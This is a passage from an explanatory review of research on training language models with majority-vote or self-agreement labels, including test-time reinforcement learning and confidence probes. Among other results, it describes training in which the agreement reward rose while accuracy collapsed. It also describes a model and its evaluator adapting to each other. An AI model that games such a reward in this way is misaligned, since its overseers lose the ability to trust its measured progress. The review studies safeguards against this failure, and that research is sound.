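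Even without a dramatic collapse, agreement can rise while accuracy does not improve. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, asked each question in 4 to 15 differently worded prompts and trained the model toward the majority answer. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this raised agreement between prompts by an average of 11.6 points and F1, a measure of classification performance, by 8.9 points across 11 datasets. But on the three datasets where the majority labels were least reliable, F1 stayed flat or fell while agreement rose. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% and F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. Both changes were larger for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose agreement on WiC rose from 59.5% to 65.1% while its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

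### Questions with a confident wrong majority

Gkountouras and colleagues measured how the effect of training depends on the state of the majority. Their method has the model write 32 solutions to each problem, then picks the most probable one that reaches the majority answer. A frozen copy of the model reads this solution and then computes next-token probabilities along all 32. The model learns to match these probabilities without seeing the chosen solution, so it learns from more than a reward of 0 or 1. On AMC, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 66.0% to 76.5%, compared with 70.3% for TTRL.

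They then sorted 1,493 results from three models by the most common answer before training:

| Most common answer before training | Results | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, in fewer than half of the samples | 239 | +21.5 points |
| Right, in at least half | 875 | +4.3 points |
| Wrong, in fewer than half | 338 | +2.6 points |
| Wrong, in at least half | 41 | −3.0 points |

The change is negative only where the model was confidently wrong, as the toy case predicts. The loss is small partly because right answers were already in the minority on those questions, so their share had less room to fall. Confident errors were also rare, and the 41 results reduce the average gain over all 1,493 by less than 0.1 points. Confident errors would reduce the average gain more on a task like FinQA, where Qwen3-8B makes them far more often.

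The 2.6-point gain on problems where a wrong answer had a weak lead doesn't fit the toy case, in which any wrong majority grows. Training also corrected some wrong majorities. On AMC, majority-vote accuracy rose from 83.1% to 85.5%, and the share of problems with at least one right answer in 32 samples rose from 85.5% to 90.4%. This is further evidence that training on some problems can help with others.

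In one experiment, confidently wrong labels did no significant harm. *MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) built a memory of short instructions for solving problems, with small classifiers that choose which instruction to use at each step. When a model's sampled answers to a question agreed, the common answer became the label for training these classifiers. With GPT-4.1-mini, these labels were right 76% to 97% of the time across six benchmarks. On AIME 2025, 17 of the 30 problems had an agreed answer, and 13 of those were right. Removing the four wrong ones from the training data changed the final accuracy from 60.33% to 60.00%, well within the noise.

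Tong and Gong suggest that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain useful steps, so removing it also removes good examples. This is plausible for a system that learns how to solve problems, but it is less reassuring for a truthfulness probe, which has to judge the final answer. The experiment also involved only four wrong labels, and GPT-4.1-mini stayed frozen, so the wrong labels couldn't make it repeat those errors more often.

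### Teaching a model to state a probe's confidence

A probe's scores can also train a model. Xi and colleagues did this because a user who sees only a model's text can't apply a probe to its hidden states. Their method teaches the model to write the probe's score as its stated confidence:

1. A reasoning model answers each question 20 times and states a confidence between 1 and 100 each time.
2. A probe reads the hidden state just before each final answer and estimates the chance that the answer is correct.
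3. The method replaces the stated confidence with the probe's estimate. In one example, the model wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The probe's score changed this to 66. (The right answer is Glasgow.)
4. Another language model checks that the wording of the response still fits the new number, and the base version of the original model trains on the responses that pass.

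The probe's own labels were based on known answers rather than self-agreement, and recorded whether the model had correctly answered each of 10,000 TriviaQA training questions. Qwen3-32B-Instruct graded the answers, and the researchers checked 700 examples by hand.

The method improved calibration on three datasets that were not used to train the probe. The average gap between Qwen3-14B's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.542 to 0.113. When Xi and colleagues instead trained the model to state its self-agreement, the gap fell only to 0.236. The two methods differed less for Ministral-3-8B, whose gap was 0.140 with the probe's scores and 0.169 with self-agreement.

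More accurate labels didn't produce better results. The share of a question's sampled answers that were correct estimated accuracy more closely than the probe did, but training on it left a gap of 0.227 for Qwen3-14B. The proposed explanation is that the probe's score depends on the model's hidden state, so the model can learn to reproduce it on new questions. If a difference in accuracy isn't reflected in the hidden state, the model can only memorize it for each training question separately. Agreement labels could be easy to learn for a similar reason, even when they are wrong.

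The trained model also inherited the probe's failure to flag wrong options that a model chooses regardless of the order they are listed in, and it stated high confidence in them. But the method trains the model only once, with a probe whose labels came from outside, so it isn't a full feedback loop. It would become one if researchers repeatedly fitted a new probe to the trained model's self-agreement and trained the model on that probe's scores. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stalls or declines.

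### Filtering by votes

The simplest safeguard is to train only on questions where a strong majority of the model's answers agree. Shafayat and colleagues ranked the questions in DAPO by the share of the model's answers that matched its most common answer, and kept the top third. Training then ran for three passes through the data without collapsing, and the model reached about the same accuracy as when trained on correct answers to all of DAPO.

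In experiments by Gkountouras and colleagues, the same idea lowered accuracy on AMC from 76.5% to 72.1% when the majority answer had to have at least half of the votes. Their breakdown by majority suggests that this happens because the filter removes questions on which the majority is right but weak, where training helps most, and keeps those on which the model is confidently wrong. The filter also had less room to help, because their method doesn't collapse in its single pass through the data. They also tested two variants of TTRL that rely more on strong or stable majorities. These scored 71.0% and 70.5%, barely above TTRL's 70.3%, on a set of 83 problems.

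Other proposals keep every question but use more information from the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reducing many samples to one winning answer discards useful information, including right answers that came second. But the full distribution doesn't show which losing answer is right. Wang and colleagues make training more cautious where the vote is close, and their method matched or beat the best competing one in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Their method addresses only sampling noise, and all of these methods would treat a wrong answer with 95% of the votes as reliable.

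A related approach rewards variety. In Hwang and Hwang's experiment on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and raised the chance of finding at least one right answer in 32 samples, although single answers became less accurate than with TTRL alone. Hwang and Hwang also prove that a push toward variety that treats all answers alike can't change their order, so it can keep a right answer available but can't move it ahead of a more popular wrong one. Too strong a push also erases the model's knowledge. In their analysis of a question with ten possible answers, a strength above about 0.28 always makes all ten equally likely.

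### Freezing the labeler

Taking every label from a fixed copy of the model breaks the feedback loop. Shafayat and colleagues used the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B to compute majority-vote labels once, then trained on those labels throughout. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated labels, and the model reached about the same accuracy.

Results from Gkountouras and colleagues support the same conclusion. Training collapsed within a few steps when the copy that guided it shared weights with the model being trained. With a frozen copy, one pass through the data worked well. A second pass with new samples and a new copy added at most one point, and a third pass reversed the gains.

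Freezing the labeler doesn't correct its mistakes. On question B in the toy case, the first vote produces a wrong label 73% of the time, and enough training on that label could make the model give the wrong answer every time. But the wrong label can't spread through later rounds of voting, and the model can't get more reward by giving the same answer to everything.

### Outside checks

A small set of problems with known answers can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so the model kept most of its gains. The agreement reward couldn't have shown when to stop, because it rose while accuracy collapsed. Stopping early limits the damage but doesn't improve the labels.

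Checking the answers themselves can change the labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop as the toy case, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gains a larger share of the vote each round. It proposes checking answers with an external tool before accepting the consensus, so that a popular wrong answer can lose. This suits mathematics, where a program can often test a result, but it is harder to apply to the factual questions that most truthfulness probes are trained on. A calculator can't check who painted a picture, and a search has the limits described earlier.
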